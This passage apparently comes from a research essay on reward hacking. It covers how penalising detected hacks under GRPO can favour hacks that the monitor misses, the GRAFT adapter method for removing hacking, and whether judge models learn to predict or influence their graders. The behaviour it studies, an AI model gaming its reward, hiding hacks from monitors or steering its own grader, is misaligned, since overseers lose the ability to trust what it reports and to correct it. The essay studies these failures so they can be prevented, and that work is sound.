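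Under GRPO, penalizing the hacks that a monitor detects can strengthen the push towards those it misses. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a hard task. Five fail, two use a hack that the monitor detects, and one uses a hack that it misses. Without a penalty, the three hacks each earn a reward of 1 and have an advantage of 1.29. Cutting the detected hacks' reward to 0 leaves the undetected hack as the only rewarded attempt and roughly doubles its advantage, to 2.65.

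Hu and colleagues' method, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which weights should learn from each attempt. It adds two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to the network:

1. During training, the policy uses both adapters.
2. When the monitor detects a hack, the attempt keeps its high reward but updates only the "forget" adapter.
3. Every other attempt updates both the "forget" and the "retain" adapters.
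4. After training, the developers delete the "forget" adapter.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the paper on GRAFT, suggests two reasons why the method can stop hacks that the monitor misses, even though those hacks still update the "retain" adapter. First, a policy that already earns reward through detectable hacks gains little from finding others. In the example, if the other seven attempts had all used the detectable hack, every attempt would succeed and the undetected one would have no advantage. Second, what the "forget" adapter learns from detected hacks may make undetected ones likely as well. When a hack is already likely, training on it makes smaller updates to the "retain" adapter.

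In Hu and colleagues' experiments, deleting the "forget" adapter could prevent reward hacks, including ones that the monitors could not detect, and the policy still learned the intended task. They used only small models and simple monitors. A language model would be a plausible monitor for training a commercial model, but it might interact with the method differently.

GRAFT can fail in two ways. Legitimate attempts also update the "forget" adapter, so useful skills may end up there and be lost when it is removed. If what the model learns from detected hacks does not generalize to undetected ones, the "retain" adapter learns the undetected hacks, as in ordinary training. Developers with several monitors could use some to lower rewards and others to direct updates.

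The method targets hacking and would probably do less to reduce reward-seeking. If a policy thinks about its grader and then does the task properly, a monitor for hacks has nothing to detect, so both adapters would learn the habit.

### Could a reward model learn the same habit?

A generative reward model trained by reinforcement learning is itself graded by a program that compares its verdict with a hidden label. Højmark and colleagues tested models as coders and agents, not as judges, so applying their findings to reward models is an inference.

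The same mechanism should apply to a judge trained to match labellers' choices. A judge that predicts which response the labellers chose may match more labels than one that considers only which response is better, particularly where labellers have predictable biases. If so, training will reinforce the guessing. Nobody could tell from accuracy on the training data alone which of the two a judge was doing. The difference would begin to matter when the judge supplies rewards for a policy, because there is then no label to match. The judge might keep predicting what labellers would have said, including their mistakes, even if its developers had told it to apply a different standard.

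The pressure to aim at the score is probably weaker on a judge than on a policy trained for many kinds of work. Judging is a single kind of task, and the variety argument suggests that training on one kind of task favours tricks specific to that task. A judge trained on fixed pairs also cannot affect the labels, so it can learn to predict its grader but gets no practice in influencing it.

Both limits weaken when one network is both the policy and the reward model, as in URPO or DeepSeek-V4. If the network learns a habit of thinking about graders while writing code, that habit could carry over to its judging through the shared weights. Some designs also let the judging side affect its own reward. For example, EvoLM's rubric writer can get more reward by learning which rubrics widen the gaps between the smaller judge's scores.

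The test with synthetic documents would work on judges with little change. One copy of a judge would learn that the label checker favours long responses while users want short ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy then chose the longer response more often than the second did on the same pairs, the judge would be seeking reward too.
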